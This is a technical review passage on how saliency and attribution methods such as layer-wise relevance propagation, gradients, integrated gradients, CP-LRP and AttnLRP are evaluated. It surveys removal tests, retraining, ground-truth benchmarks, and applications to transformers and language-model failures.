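A photograph with patches of random pixels is unlike anything in the training data, so the class score may fall because the network has lost evidence or because the patches are unfamiliar. To measure the effect of unfamiliarity, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a trained ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new ResNet-50 trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still contained enough information to classify most of the photographs, and most of the original fall came from the altered images being unfamiliar to the network.

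Samek and colleagues replaced a much smaller part of each image, so the damage was probably smaller. The random order also provides a baseline with the same problem, but it does not remove the problem entirely, because scattered patches and one large hole may disrupt a network to different degrees.

The test result also depends on the filling. In a picture of a white digit on black, painting a region black removes strokes but leaves the background as it was. This favours any method that gives black pixels a score of zero, as gradient×input does. But the background can contain evidence too. Samek and colleagues note that a network recognises a "3" partly by the gaps on its left, where extra strokes would turn it into an "8". Random values would disturb these gaps, which black would leave unchanged.

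### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining the network after each removal, which they call ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They compute a map for every training and test image, replace the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, and train new networks on the result. A better map should lead to lower accuracy in the new networks. They tested three collections of photographs at five levels of removal, training five networks for each combination.

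Their comparison covered the plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, along with versions of each that combine maps from 15 noisy copies of the image. It did not include LRP. None of the three basic methods did better than a random choice of pixels. SmoothGrad did worse than a single map, although its pictures look cleaner. Two other ways of combining the same noisy maps, averaging the squared scores and taking their variance (VarGrad), did far better than random.

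Squaring matters because positive and negative gradients cancel in an ordinary average. If a pixel's gradient is 1 in half the copies and −1 in the other half, SmoothGrad gives it 0, while the average square is 1. The output responds to that pixel, even though the direction differs between copies. Some apparent noise in a gradient map can therefore help locate the important pixels.

A poor result in ROAR does not prove that a map is wrong about the original network, because ROAR tests newly trained networks. Hooker and colleagues' own demonstration illustrates this. They generated data with 16 features that shared a random disturbance, and only four of the features contained the signal. They then deleted the twelve uninformative features first, which is the worst possible order. The accuracy of a linear model fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held until all twelve were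 gone. They conclude that testing without retraining wrongly gives a bad ranking a good score.

But the original model could use those twelve features to estimate and subtract the disturbance they shared with the other four. Deleting them therefore damaged that model, even though a new one could learn to manage without them. Retraining measures which features contain information about the label, while the plain removal test measures which features a particular network depends on, though its result also includes the damage from unnatural inputs.

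Retraining also introduces new clues. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the new network can learn from the positions of the missing pixels. If a map outlines a bird perfectly, the deleted area has the shape of a bird, and the new network may recognise it by its silhouette. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found that they could often improve a method's result by processing its maps without using the network or the data, which cannot add information about the network's decisions. They attribute the improvement to a bias in favour of blurry maps, which they also found in a variant of the test called ROAD. A method may therefore rank higher in ROAR because its maps are blurry, and smooth LRP maps might well benefit from this bias.

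In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) instead trained one network on images that kept only the highest-ranked pixels and another on images that kept only the lowest-ranked ones, then subtracted the second network's accuracy from the first's. A random ranking gives zero on average, and a negative result means that the lowest-ranked pixels were more useful. They studied only gradient maps, on four image collections, for ordinary networks and for networks trained to withstand adversarial changes. For a small network trained on house numbers, the gradient ranking was better than random at every fraction of pixels kept. Across the four collections, though, the gradients of ordinary networks could rank pixels very poorly, while those of adversarially trained networks ranked them reasonably well.

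### Images with a planted answer

A more direct test uses images built so that the tester knows where the evidence is. Checking whether a map highlights the main object in an ordinary photograph is not enough, because the network may have used the background, and a map that always highlights the centre of the image would also do well.

Shah and colleagues built images from two blocks, one above the other. One block contained a handwritten digit, which determined the class, and the other always contained the same square with two diagonals. The digit appeared at random in the upper or lower block. The gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both blocks, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

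The cause, which Shah and colleagues call feature leakage, is that the gradient marks places where the digit appears in other images. A linear classifier is the simplest example. It needs weights in both blocks because the digit can be in either, and its gradient equals those weights whatever the image contains. For networks with one hidden layer, Shah and colleagues prove that leakage occurs on a simplified version of the data as the number of neurons grows without limit. The gradient still correctly measures the network's sensitivity, because drawing part of a digit in the uninformative block could change the class score, but it does not show where the evidence was in this image. Multiplying the gradient by the input would not necessarily solve the problem, since the square and its diagonals also contain bright pixels.

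*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) introduced the largest test of this kind that includes both families of methods. Samek is also one of LRP's inventors. The test uses computer-generated scenes of 3 to 10 objects on a plain grey surface, with a question about each scene. The answer to a question such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" depends on a single object. The program that draws the scene records which pixels belong to that object, so the relevant area is known exactly.

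There are 39,761 simple questions like this one. Another 100,000 questions involve comparisons, counting and relations between objects. Each comes with a short program that answers it step by step, for example by selecting all the shiny objects and then finding the small brown sphere among them. The objects the program selects along the way determine the relevant area, which can be defined in several ways. The strictest definition includes only objects that the question has to single out.

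Unlike the removal tests, CLEVR-XAI leaves the images and the network unchanged. Arras and colleagues explained a network that answers 98.2% of the simple questions correctly, and they used only questions it had answered correctly. A wrong answer can mean that the network used the wrong object. For example, when it answered that a yellow ball was brown, the LRP map highlighted a brown cylinder nearby. That map may have correctly shown what the network used, but it would have scored zero.

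They measured each map in two ways. The first is the share of the map's total that falls on the target. For the second, they took as many top-ranked pixels as the target has and calculated the proportion that lie on it. The average target covers about 2.6% of the image, so a uniform map would score about 0.026 on the first measure. The table gives the average scores for the simple questions. Its last column gives the first measure for only those targets larger than 1,000 pixels, which is about 6% of the image.

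| Method | Share of total on target | Top-ranked pixels on target | Share of total, large targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP: positive-only with the pixel rule | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Positive-only rule in every layer | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.82 |
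| Gradient×input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.77 |

LRP scores clearly higher than the gradient, including on the harder questions. With the strictest definition of the relevant objects, the first measure is 0.82 for LRP and 0.45 for the gradient. The difference is much smaller for large targets, where LRP scores 0.91 and the gradient 0.82. The gradient is therefore weak mainly at finding small objects among others.

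For the scores in the first column, Arras and colleagues had to combine three colour channels into one value per pixel, and summing the squares of the channels gave the best results on this measure. Squaring favours concentrated maps. If a map gives 3 to a pixel on the target and 1 to a pixel elsewhere, 75% of its total is on the target before squaring and 90% after. The squared LRP maps no longer add up to the class score, so the scores are not shares of it, and the maps' success is not evidence for conservation.

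### Two tests that seem to disagree

The best-performing LRP version uses the positive-only rule in all the hidden layers. Sixt and colleagues had criticised this version most, because its maps barely depend on the later layers. Arras and colleagues consider their results at odds with that criticism. Their own network had 12 layers, and they suggest that the problem may become serious only in very deep networks. However, Sixt and colleagues found almost complete convergence in a six-layer network, which is hard to reconcile with that suggestion.

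A better explanation is that the network combines the question with the image after the convolutional layers, so a different question produces different activations in the layers above. LRP divides relevance in proportion to those activations, so the map changes with the question even if the choice of class doesn't affect it. Sixt and colleagues kept the image and its activations fixed and changed only the class. Arras and colleagues always explained the network's own answer and did not check whether the map for "metal" differs from the map for "rubber" when the question stays the same.

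The convolutional layers also could blur the map only slightly. There are four of them, with 3 by 3 filters that move two positions at a time, so each position in the last layer depends on at most 31 by 31 pixels of a 128 by 128 image. Even complete convergence in these layers could spread relevance only within a patch of that size.

Both findings can therefore be correct. The positive-only rule located the object the network used, but it may still fail to show why the network gave one answer rather than another. This failure matters less in CLEVR-XAI, where every possible answer to a simple question depends on the same object.

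Arras and colleagues' results also conflict with those from ROAR, in which integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random. They suspect that retraining takes the test too far from the network the maps are meant to explain. A weakness of their own test is that it assumes the network uses only the target. For questions about shape, the network might also use an object's shadow, which lies outside the marked area. To check this, they repeated the test with questions about colour alone, which the network can answer only from the object itself. The results hardly changed, with 0.87 for LRP and 0.49 for the gradient.

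### How much depends on the settings

LRP's results on CLEVR-XAI depend on which rule is used in which layers. Arras and colleagues report that LRP-ε did very poorly when used in every layer, as expected if it behaves like gradient×input, which is near the bottom of the table. Using LRP-ε only in the last three layers gave results equal to or slightly below the best, while using it in all the fully connected layers was consistently worse.

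Other methods were just as sensitive to their settings. Integrated gradients scored 0.71 with the average colour as its baseline, but only 0.27 with a black image, the baseline its inventors used. SmoothGrad scored at least 0.10 lower on the first measure with the noise level and number of copies that Smilkov and colleagues recommend, which left it little better than the plain gradient. In this test, a poor setting could lower a method's score by more than the gap between neighbouring rows of the table.

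More recent networks show the same dependence. Binder and colleagues warn against setting β too high or γ too low, either of which gives more weight to negative contributions. They base this warning on removal tests with 1,000 ImageNet images, and it held for ResNet-50, EfficientNetV2-S and the image transformer SwinV2-T. Like CLEVR-XAI, these tests favour rules that play down negative contributions, whereas in 2015 LRP-ε had done slightly better than LRP-αβ.

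No single value of γ suits every network. Binder and colleagues show two SwinV2-T maps for a photograph of a tricycle, presenting γ = 10 as too low and γ = 1,000 as appropriate. An earlier LRP recipe for VGG-16 used values from 1 down to 0.01. Using that recipe on SwinV2-T would produce a poor map, with no warning that anything was wrong. A γ as large as 1,000 may also make the map insensitive to the class, as the positive-only rule does.

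These removal tests compare LRP settings with one another, not with the gradient. Binder and colleagues compared LRP with gradient methods only on how quickly averaged maps settle. For faithfulness, they cite earlier studies in which LRP variants did consistently well, and they add in their preprint that the reasons are still poorly understood. The evidence that LRP outperforms the gradient is therefore good for older image classifiers but less certain for current ones.

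### Is it fair to tune on the test?

Arras and colleagues used the simple questions both to choose the best version of each method and to report its results. They acknowledge that machine learning developers normally tune on one set of data and report results on another. With almost 40,000 questions, luck could have inflated the scores only slightly. The chosen settings also worked on the complex questions, although these used the same images.

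A more serious concern is that LRP had more options to tune than the gradient. Arras and colleagues could vary LRP's rule in each part of the network, its rule for the pixels and its treatment of normalisation layers. For the gradient, they could only choose whether to square it, apart from the ways of combining colours that were open to every method. A method with more versions is more likely to have one that suits the test. The comparison is therefore fair as a measure of what each method can achieve when someone knows the right answer in advance, but not as a guide to what a user will get, because a user with an ordinary photograph has no marked target to tune on.

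A removal test needs no marked target, so users can tune on it, but they then select the rule that best matches one way of deleting pixels. A fairer comparison would give each method the same number of tuning attempts, tune on one set of images, and report results on others with a different kind of deletion. Samek and colleagues avoided this problem in the 2015 comparison by fixing their LRP settings beforehand, which makes the result more convincing than its age and authorship might suggest.

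### Predicting what the network will do

A map can locate the right region and still be of little use to the viewer. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) reports an online study, with separate groups of participants, of what people learn from LRP maps of an image classifier. The maps helped participants notice some of the specific image features the network was sensitive to, but gave them very limited help in predicting its output for new images.

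This is consistent with the limits of a map, which may show that a network used a cat's ears but not how the score would change if the ears were hidden or belonged to a fox. The gradient describes the effect of only a very small change, and a new photograph differs from the old one in almost every pixel. The study tested LRP maps, so it doesn't show whether people would have predicted better with gradient maps. Alqaraawi and colleagues recommend that researchers look beyond explanations of single predictions.

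## Does redistribution do better in transformers?

Most of the tests so far used image classifiers built from ReLU layers, where LRP-0 gives the same map as gradient×input. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain steps that make the two maps differ. LRP needs new rules for those steps, and with these rules it does much better than gradient×input on most tests.

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer updates the vectors first with an attention step, which passes information between tokens, and then with a small ordinary network, which processes each token separately. To explain a prediction, researchers usually add up the scores of all the numbers in a token's vector to get one score per token.

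### Why gradient×input stops adding up

The attention step computes a query, a key and a value from each token's vector. Multiplying one token's query by another token's key gives a number z, which measures how well the two match. For each token, a softmax turns these numbers into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1. The output o is the weighted average of the values:

o = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ, with aᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

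Transformers also normalise their vectors to keep the numbers in a steady range. Layer normalisation subtracts the average of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Llama and many other recent models only divide by the vector's overall size.

In a ReLU network without biases, gradient×input adds up to the class score because doubling the input doubles the output. But doubling a vector does not change its normalised version, and when scaling the input leaves a function's output unchanged, gradient×input adds up to zero. For example, dividing the vector (3, 4) by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8). The slopes of the first output are 0.128 and −0.096, so gradient×input gives 0.384 and −0.384. These scores add up to zero, but the output is 0.6.

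Attention causes the opposite error because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. The product av has slope v with respect to a and slope a with respect to v, so gradient×input assigns the whole of av to each factor and counts it twice. Ali, Schnake and colleagues traced the failure to attention and normalisation in *XAI for Transformers* (2022).

Their remedy, now known as CP-LRP, treats the attention weights and the normalisation factors as constants. The attention output is then an ordinary weighted sum of the values, and dividing by 5 is the same as multiplying by 0.2. In the example, the scores become 0.6 and 0, which add up to the output. In an attention step, all the relevance goes to the values and none to the queries and keys.

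CP-LRP therefore shows how much each word's value contributed, but not what made the network attend to that word. For example, to continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", a network has to pick out "keys" rather than "cabinet", and CP-LRP doesn't show how it does this.

### Sharing relevance with the attention weights

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues introduced AttnLRP in 2024 to include this part of the calculation. When the network multiplies two numbers, AttnLRP gives each of them half of the product's relevance. If the attention output o has relevance R, each weight and each value receives

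R(aᵢ) = R(vᵢ) = aᵢvᵢ / (2o) · R

apart from the small term ε that keeps the division stable. The relevance of the weights then passes back through the softmax:

R(zᵢ) = zᵢ · (R(aᵢ) − aᵢ · Σₖ R(aₖ))

Finally, the query and the key behind each z share its relevance equally.

Suppose that a token attends to two others with pre-softmax scores z = 1.10 and z = 0, which give attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If the values are 2 and 6, the output is 1.5 + 1.5 = 3. To distribute a relevance of 3, CP-LRP gives 1.5 to each value, while AttnLRP gives 0.75 to each value and 0.75 to each weight. AttnLRP's softmax rule then gives the first score a relevance of 1.10 × (0.75 − 0.75 × 1.5) = −0.41 and the second a relevance of 0. The negative relevance makes sense because the first value is below the weighted average of 3, so more attention to it would lower the output, an effect that CP-LRP cannot show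 because it gives the weights no relevance.

However, the AttnLRP scores add up to only 1.5 − 0.41 = 1.09. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) explains the loss by comparing the softmax to a layer with a bias. The attention weights are positive even when every z is zero, so part of the output does not come from the z values. This interpretation is reasonable, but it means AttnLRP gives up strict conservation, the property Bach and colleagues used to define LRP.

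### A few altered slopes

Arras and colleagues also show that a program can compute both methods as gradient×input with some of the slopes changed. The program runs the network as usual but marks certain quantities as constants, so that backpropagation ignores them. For AttnLRP's equal split, it writes the product av as ½av + ½av and marks the second half as constant. The value of the product stays the same, but its slope with respect to a is now ½v instead of v. If g is the derivative of the class score with respect to the product, the product's relevance is R = av · g, and the factor a receives

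R(a) = a · ½v · g = ½R

The table shows what each method does on the way back through a transformer.

| Step | Gradient×input | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | True slope | Scale held constant | Scale held constant |
| Attention weight times value | True slopes | Weight held constant | Both slopes halved |
| Softmax | True slope | Skipped | True slope |
| Query times key | True slopes | Skipped | Both slopes halved |
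| Activation function | True slope | Output divided by input | Output divided by input |

The replacement in the last row is the same one that separates LRP-ε from gradient×input in a network of tanh neurons. Using altered slopes is also faster than calculating the relevance explicitly at each layer. Arras and colleagues measured a speedup over the original AttnLRP software of 1.8 to 2.0 times on BERT-base, an older language model, and 1.5 to 1.6 times on Llama-3.2-1B.

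In practice, layer-wise relevance propagation in a transformer differs from gradient-only attribution in just a few steps of the backward pass. With those steps changed, the modified gradients no longer predict how a small change to the input would affect the output. Experiments are needed to determine whether the changes give better explanations.

### Finding the subject of a verb

Arras and colleagues tested the methods on grammar. English verbs agree with their subjects, so a model that chooses between "is" and "are" should rely on the subject. They took about 29,000 examples from real text and marked the subject of each verb with a parser, a program that analyses grammar. For each example a model got right, they used each method to explain the difference between the model's scores for the two verb forms. They checked whether the subject was among the two tokens with the highest attribution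 scores. The plain gradient here is the unsigned size of each token's gradient.

| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.705 | 0.884 |
| CP-LRP | 0.688 | 0.738 | 0.690 |
| Gradient | 0.775 | 0.592 | 0.283 |
| Gradient×input | 0.292 | 0.262 | 0.365 |
| Random scores | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.241 |

Gradient×input did badly on every model and was slightly worse than random on GPT-2. The plain gradient did as well as AttnLRP on BERT-base but was barely better than random on Llama. Results were similar for larger models from the same three families. AttnLRP did best on BERT and Llama, CP-LRP did better than AttnLRP on GPT-2, and both did better than the plain gradient.

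Arras and colleagues could not explain why the two LRP versions rank differently across model families with such similar components. On GPT-2, both performed worse than ALTI-Logit, another method that holds attention weights constant. The results therefore give good reason to prefer LRP to gradient×input, but no general reason to prefer one LRP version to the other.

Arras and colleagues also counted how often a token's sign was right, assuming that the subject should have a positive score and every other token a negative score or zero. The LRP versions scored between 0.23 and 0.45, below the 0.5 expected from random signs. They conclude that the assumption is wrong, which is plausible because other words can also carry evidence. "These", for example, shows that a plural noun follows. But this also casts doubt on the main test, which treats the subject as the only correct answer.

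Scores on such tests can depend heavily on which word is marked as the answer. An earlier benchmark mistakenly used the first subject in each sentence, even if it belonged to a different verb. When Arras and colleagues used the correct subjects, one score for ALTI-Logit on GPT-2 small rose from about 0.60 to 0.81.

### Genes in place of words

*Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues, 2026) compares the methods on two kinds of transformer that identify cell types. Cell2Sentence models are language models that read a cell as a list of gene names, starting with the most active gene. scGPT models read each gene's name together with its level of activity. In both, a single added layer predicts the cell type.

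The removal test was run twice, once deleting the highest-ranked genes first and once deleting the lowest-ranked genes first, and the area between the two curves was measured. A good map gives a large area, because the class score falls quickly when the highest-ranked genes are deleted first and slowly when the lowest-ranked are. Deleting genes also produces inputs unfamiliar to the model, which affects both curves, so subtracting one from the other removes some of that influence.

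| Method | Cell2Sentence (Pythia-410M) | Cell2Sentence (Gemma2-2B) | scGPT Blood |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP with constant attention weights | 1.198 | 1.085 | 4.948 |
| LRP with AttnLRP's rules | 1.283 | 0.945 | 5.140 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.160 | 0.068 | −1.576 |
| Gradient×input | −0.600 | −0.121 | 0.268 |
| Random order | 0.013 | 0.005 | −0.008 |

Both versions of LRP beat gradient×input on all three models. On the Cell2Sentence models, gradient×input had the order partly backwards, since deleting its lowest-ranked genes did more damage than deleting its highest-ranked ones.

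Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used the same test to choose the LRP rules for each model. This could matter for the narrow lead over integrated gradients on the Pythia model, but not for the comparison with gradient×input, which did much worse than both versions. They did not test the plain gradient.

The choice between the two LRP versions sometimes matters very little. In a larger model that predicts how cells respond to an altered gene, swapping one set of attention rules for the other in part of the network barely changed the ranking of genes, with rank correlations of 0.95 or higher.

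A faithful map can also give a biologist little new information. In simulated cells with known links between genes, LRP scores for the altered gene recovered those links about as well as the model's predictions alone did.

### Scoring parts of the network

Researchers who study how language models work often want to score internal components, such as attention heads, which carry out attention in parallel. Activation patching measures a component's effect directly. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, such as two sentences with different names, copies one component's activation from one run into the other, and records how the output changes. Each component needs its own run, so patching is slow when there are many thousands of them.

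Attribution patching estimates all the effects from one backward pass. It multiplies the difference between a component's activations in the two runs by the gradient of the output with respect to that component. This is gradient×input with the second run as the reference, so it has the same problems that gradients have in deep networks. Relevance patching (RelP), which Rezaei Jafari and others proposed in 2025, keeps the difference between the activations but replaces the gradient with LRP's altered slopes, so it needs about as much computation as attribution patching.

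Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) compared a method closely related to AttnLRP with attribution patching in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*. By default, their method gives half the weight in an attention step to the values and a quarter each to the queries and keys, as AttnLRP in effect does, and it handles the softmax the same way. They used each method to rank the attention heads and neurons of Llama-3.1-8B, then switched components off or restored them in that order and tracked the probability of the correct word. On sentences that state a fact, their method scored 123.5 in total, against 81.4 for attribution patching.

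The lead almost disappeared on a second task, in which the model must work out which of two people received something. The scores were 86.9 and 84.4, while a much simpler method, ranking attention heads by the size of their activations, scored 92.9. Jantsch and colleagues also compared their scores for all 1,024 attention heads on this task with activation patching results. The correlation was 0.80, so the fast method found most of the heads with large effects.

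The average gap between the sum of the input scores and the model's output, relative to that output, was 0.73 for redistribution and 1.01 for gradient×input. Scores that added up to zero would have a gap of 1. Redistribution did better, but most of the output was still missing from the sum. Someone who chooses such a method because its scores account for the prediction should check the total first.

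Methods that learn the ranking may do better than either family. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) trains a score for every component so that the highest-ranked ones preserve the model's behaviour, however many the user keeps. On a public benchmark with 12 combinations of model and task, this beat every other method tested, including gradient×input, integrated gradients and AttnLRP. It needs a training run for each task, whereas the backward methods need only a few passes. The result suggests that optimising a ranking for its purpose works better than choosing backward rules by hand, provided that purpose can be stated exactly.

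### The order of multiplication

LRP maps can depend on how a network computes its function, and AttnLRP's equal split creates a new form of this old problem. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows this with the product x₁x₂x₃ at inputs 2, 3 and 4, where the output is 24.

If the network first multiplies x₁ by x₂, their product and x₃ each receive 12. The product's 12 then splits into 6 for x₁ and 6 for x₂. If the network first multiplies x₂ by x₃, x₁ receives 12 and the other two inputs get 6 each.

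| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split, computed as (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Equal split, computed as x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
| Gradient×input | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |

Setting any one of the three inputs to zero reduces the output from 24 to zero, so leave-one-out attributes 24 to each input. Gradient×input gives the same attributions, so under both methods they sum to 72, three times the output. Integrated gradients attributes 8 to each input, which sums to the output.

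To see whether the grouping matters in a trained network, You and colleagues removed the softmax from an attention layer, leaving a product of queries, keys and values that a program can multiply in either order. They built two versions with the same weights, one for each order, and trained them to recognise small images of handwritten digits. The versions computed the same function, but the correlation between their AttnLRP maps was only 0.79. Integrated gradients gave identical maps for both.

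Ordinary transformers have a softmax between the two multiplications, which prevents this regrouping. You et al. therefore say only that standard attention may have the same problem. CP-LRP also depends on more than the function being computed. The product av is the same whichever factor we call the weight, but CP-LRP gives all the relevance to the one we call the value.

### When two measures of faithfulness disagree

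You and colleagues then tested which LRP version comes closer to leave-one-out in a real language model. They used BERT-base to classify film reviews as positive or negative, with single sentences from the SST dataset and full reviews from IMDB. For each text, they hid one token at a time, recorded the change in the class score, and calculated how well these changes correlated with each method's scores. They also ran the removal test in both directions.

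| Method | SST: correlation with leave-one-out | SST: removal test | IMDB: correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB: removal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Leave-one-out itself | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

On SST, CP-LRP agreed with leave-one-out much more closely than AttnLRP did, but AttnLRP did slightly better on the removal test. On IMDB, CP-LRP did better on the removal test, and the two methods agreed with leave-one-out to almost the same degree.

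The measures can disagree because leave-one-out removes one token at a time and leaves the others in place, while the removal test deletes tokens cumulatively. Suppose a review calls a film both "superb" and "wonderful", and either word alone is enough for a positive verdict. Leave-one-out then gives both words a score of zero, although deleting both would change the verdict.

The function max(x₁, x₂) + x₃ behaves the same way. At (3, 3, 1) it returns 4, and the leave-one-out scores are (0, 0, 1). Deleting inputs from the highest score down removes x₃ first and gives outputs of 3, 3 and 0. A map of (1.5, 1.5, 1) ranks x₃ last, and its deletion order gives 4, 1 and 0. The average drop from the original output, including the starting point, is 1.5 for leave-one-out and 1.75 for the other map. The second map therefore does better on the removal test, even though its correlation with leave-one-out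 is −1, the lowest possible.

Long reviews contain more repetition than single sentences do, which may be why leave-one-out did so badly on the IMDB removal test. You et al. suggest that related words in longer texts also explain CP-LRP's smaller lead on that test.

The removal test also measures two different abilities. On SST, AttnLRP was better at finding the tokens whose deletion destroyed the prediction, and CP-LRP was better at finding the ones the model could do without. Leave-one-out is more useful to someone who wants to know which single word to change, while the removal test is more useful to someone looking for all the evidence behind a prediction.

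You et al. attribute much of AttnLRP's disagreement with leave-one-out to its softmax rule. The rule relies on slopes, which can poorly predict the effect of removing a token. Suppose two tokens both match with z = 5 and have values 2 and 6, so the output is 4. The slope of the output with respect to the first token's z is −1, which predicts that lowering this z to 0 would raise the output by 5. But the output rises by only about 2, because it can't exceed the larger value, 6.

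To find where the AttnLRP rule does the most harm, they replaced it with CP-LRP's treatment in only some layers. Agreement with leave-one-out improved most when they replaced it in the middle and later layers. In the early layers, the AttnLRP rule sometimes helped more.

The study has clear limits, most of which You and colleagues state. It covers one language model, one simplified attention network and one arithmetic example. Hiding tokens may produce text unlike the model's training data, so leave-one-out is not a perfect reference. They tested only one gradient method, integrated gradients, so the results show little about how LRP compares with the plain gradient or gradient×input. They do not offer a better rule, but they suggest treating larger parts of the attention step as one unit, much as merging batch normalisation into neighbouring layers helps in image classifiers.

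### Keeping up with new architectures

Software can differentiate almost any network automatically, but LRP needs a rule for every kind of step. Developers have usually written these rules for whole modules, such as an attention layer, so each new module needed new rules. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) instead defines rules for 47 basic operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication. The paper's tool, DynamicLRP, handled 31,440 of the 31,465 steps in 15 networks for images, text and sound, without network-specific code.

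The main technical obstacle was that LRP needs the values of a and b to divide relevance at an addition a + b, but the software does not store them for the backward pass because the slope is 1 for both inputs. When DynamicLRP reaches such a step, it postpones the division, continues down the network until it finds stored numbers from which it can reconstruct a and b, then completes the division.

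Having a rule for every operation does not guarantee that the rules are good, though. For addition, Lee and Millan Arias suggest splitting relevance between the two numbers in proportion to their absolute values. Bach and colleagues had warned against this kind of split because it can give a positive share to an input that lowered the total.

In a removal test on an image transformer, DynamicLRP and AttnLRP both scored 1.46, while integrated gradients scored 0.10 and gradient×input about zero. On VGG16, an older ReLU classifier, DynamicLRP scored 1.77, an established LRP program 1.69 and SmoothGrad 1.50. Redistribution outscored the gradient methods by much more on the transformer, although the two tests used different gradient methods. Lee and Millan Arias also tuned their settings for the transformer, where they skipped the softmax as CP-LRP does.

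### Explaining a language model's mistakes

Tests with marked answers show little about whether a map helps with an ordinary failure. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied AttnLRP to mistakes that small open language models made on four common benchmarks. They looked for the first wrong token in each answer and an alternative that would have led the model towards a correct answer, then explained the difference between the model's scores for the two tokens.

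In one case, a model was asked to plan a trip to Japan in Shakespearean style without using commas. The model wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma. The gradient gave its highest scores to words such as "Japan" and "Shakespearean". Both AttnLRP and CP-LRP gave more importance to "not allowed" and "commas", the part of the request the model had broken.

For 60 failures, Tan and colleagues hid the highest-ranked prompt tokens one by one until the model no longer preferred the wrong token. This took an average of 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP, 2.0 with CP-LRP and 3.7 with the gradient. Both LRP versions succeeded in every case, while the gradient succeeded in 96.7%. The gradient was therefore usable but less efficient, and the choice between the LRP versions again made little difference.

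These figures cover only the failures in which Tan and colleagues found a clear pair of tokens to compare, which made up 17% to 41% of failures, depending on the benchmark. In most of the others, they found no single replacement token that would have corrected the answer.

In the cases analysed, the map of the prompt was usually enough to suggest a cause on three of the benchmarks, but many mathematical errors remained unexplained. After writing that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is about 1.4, one model continued the calculation with the digit 0 instead of 1. Scores for the tokens in the prompt cannot show how the model got the arithmetic wrong.

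Reading the maps also took judgement. When two people independently classified the same coding failures, they agreed in only 47% of cases on whether the maps explained the error. After they discussed their definitions, they agreed in 88%.
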